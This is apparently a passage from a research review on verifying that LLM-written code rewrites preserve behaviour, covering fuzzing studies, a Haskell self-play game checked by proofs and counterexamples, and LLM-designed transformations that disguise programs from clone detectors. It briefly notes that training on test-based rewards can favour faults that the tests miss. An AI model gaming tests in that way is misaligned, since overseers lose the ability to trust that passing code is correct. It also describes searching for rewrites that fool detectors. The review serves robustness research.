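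In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up Python programs without changing their behaviour. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input.

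The existing tests missed 202 of these 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22%. If all the other rewrites passed their tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were faulty. Having more tests didn't help much, as the tests missed about the same share in a dataset with 21 tests per problem as in one with three. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but training with a test-based reward could make undetected mistakes more common, because the reward penalises only the mistakes that the tests catch.

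### Self-play with proofs and counterexamples

A proof can show that two programs are equivalent on every input. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) uses proofs in a game between two copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model. One copy, Alice, writes pairs of programs, and the other, Bob, judges whether the two programs in each pair are equivalent. The programs are in Haskell, where a function's result depends only on its arguments.

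A round goes as follows:

1. Alice receives a program P and writes a second program Q. Half the time Q must be equivalent to P and come with a proof. Otherwise Q must behave differently and come with a counterexample, an input on which the two outputs differ.
2. A tool called Liquid Haskell checks the proof, or the system runs both programs on the counterexample. If the check fails, the pair is discarded.
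3. Bob sees P and Q, but not the proof or counterexample, and judges the pair ten times. The difficulty of the pair is d = 10(1 − s/10), where s is the number of correct judgements.
4. Alice trains on the hard pairs and a smaller number of easy ones. It also learns to predict the difficulty and to write the proofs that passed.

After seven rounds, Bob trains once on its own correct judgements.

Liquid Haskell translates a claim about a program into logic and passes it to an automatic solver. Take these two functions from the paper's instructions to Alice:

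```haskell
double  x = x + x
double' x = 2 * x
```

An accepted proof shows that `double x` equals `double' x` for every integer x, whereas a test checks only particular values. However, the method works poorly on functions that may never finish or are undefined for some inputs, and on large algebraic rewrites. Some Haskell functions can't be translated into its logic.

A successful counterexample shows that two programs differ, so it yields a reliable negative pair. A failed proof of equivalence is not used as a negative example, because the programs may still be equivalent, and a failed counterexample does not show that they are equivalent. DISCO does not check its injected bugs with counterexamples.

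Checking a counterexample only requires running both programs, but the check can compare their outputs incorrectly. The game is based on *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025), which used only inequivalent pairs. An early version of that paper's checker tested whether two outputs were the same object in memory, not whether they had the same value. In Python, two separate lists can have equal contents, so the checker accepted some counterexamples on which the programs agreed. A model trained on these pairs seemed to improve from 2.8% to 7.4% on a difficult test with swapped function names. With a corrected checker, the trained model scored 2.5%.

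### What Bob learned

Alice produced a valid counterexample in 903 of 1,750 attempts but a valid proof in only 34 of 1,750, so only 4% of the verified pairs were equivalent. The average difficulty rose from 0.5 to 1.2 out of 10, which means Bob still judged most pairs correctly before any training. On pairs made from new programs, training improved Bob's accuracy from 88.2% to 88.8%.

Poon and Miceli Barone then tested Bob on *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 400 program pairs in each of six categories. Half of the pairs in each category are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. Python pairs count as equivalent if both programs passed a contest website's tests. The tool that made the assembly pairs formally verified them.

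Training improved Bob's accuracy by up to 13.3 points. The table shows Bob's accuracy after training in the main experiment and in three others with different training pairs.

| EquiBench category | 34 equivalent, 903 not | 0 equivalent, 1,839 not | 62 equivalent, 78 not | 0 equivalent, 156 not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 69.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Python, different algorithms | 57.4 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
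| Python, both | 55.9 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| C, dead code removed | 51.9 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| Assembly, optimised | 51.8 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Graphics code, reorganised | 50.1 | 50.3 | 48.8 | 50.8 |

The skill carried over from Haskell to Python, but mainly for renamed variables. On the last three categories, Bob did hardly better than guessing. Poon and Miceli Barone attribute this to training on Haskell, which gives no practice with memory or machine instructions.

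They also conclude that the equivalence proofs are "uniquely responsible" for the gains in reasoning. The first two columns support this to some extent, because 34 equivalent pairs helped more than doubling the number of inequivalent pairs did. But the last two columns, which compare similar amounts of data, are evidence against it for renamed variables. That comparison is also uneven, because the 62 and 78 pairs came from 500 source programs and the 156 pairs came from only 40.

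Even if equivalent pairs do help, the proofs may not be the reason, since Bob never sees them. Without equivalent pairs, every correct answer in training is "no", so including a few may only keep Bob from answering "no" too often. Equivalent pairs checked by tests instead of proofs might work just as well, but the experiments don't include any.

On other tasks, the trained Bob solved 26.4% of the HumanEval problems in Haskell, up from 17.7%. Its accuracy at recognising security fixes in Python rose from 67.6% to 68.8%. On the CodeXGLUE vulnerability data it reached 50.5%, below the 54% that a detector would get by always answering "safe".

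None of these tasks measures invariance. Bob compares two programs side by side, whereas a vulnerability detector receives one at a time. A model could recognise a renamed copy as equivalent and still change its vulnerability prediction when given only the copy. Testing this would require transformed versions of the vulnerability data, which Poon and Miceli Barone did not use.

### Stronger provers

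Alice's low success rate is weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five recent models to prove the equivalence of 200 pairs of programs in two small artificial languages. A checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first, and 80% after the models used its error reports to correct them. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. These models were given both programs, while Alice also had to write the second one. Still, the results suggest that a stronger Alice would produce far more equivalent pairs.

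The same experiments show a weakness in Bob's training, which keeps any response with the right verdict even if its argument is faulty. Every model judged at least 66% of the pairs correctly when reasoning freely, but one produced acceptable proofs for only 36% without feedback. In one example, Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a graphics program equivalent, but its argument relied on two variables being equal at a point where they could differ. Keeping only responses with acceptable proofs would remove such arguments from the training data.

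### Beyond the hand-written list

A model that writes its own variants isn't limited to rewrites that somebody has programmed. In a test on finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, SemRep replaced a general-purpose library with its own algorithm and used a loop where competing models used recursion. None of the tools described in the earlier sections would do this. But Li and colleagues do not measure how varied SemRep's training variants were, and trivial variants also earn the reward. In the self-play game, Alice is instructed to write a genuinely different implementation, but a variant is accepted only if Liquid Haskell can prove it equivalent, which favours simple rewrites. A stricter check makes each variant more reliable but can reduce the variety of rewrites.

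In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) offer the clearest evidence that language models can widen the range of transformations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro design 20 new transformations for Python and write a program to carry out each one. These include moving code into nested functions and storing a program's state in a circular buffer. They checked the results with unit tests on 1,000 programs. Each transformation changed between 11 and 840 of the programs without causing a test to fail.

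They then searched for sequences of up to ten rewrites that would make a clone detector see a program and its variant as different. On a scale from 0 (clones) to 1 (not clones), these are the average distances that two detectors reported:

| Transformations available to the search | CodeBERT | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Four common kinds, written by hand | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| The same four kinds, written by Gemini | 0.51 | 0.29 |
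| The same four kinds, five versions of each | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| The 20 new kinds | 0.95 | 0.80 |

New kinds of rewriting hurt performance much more than new versions of the old kinds. Many of the new kinds produce code that few programmers would write, so they matter more for detecting disguised code than for everyday work.

Hooda and colleagues also tested on held-out transformations, which the SemRep and self-play experiments did not. They trained CodeBERT on the four common kinds of transformation and attacked it with the 20 new ones. Training on the hand-written versions protected it mainly against those same versions. Training on Gemini's versions protected it against both the hand-written and Gemini versions of the four kinds, but only slightly against the new kinds. Training a detector on some of the new kinds and testing it on the rest would show whether a wider range of variants leads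 to more general robustness, but they did not run this experiment.
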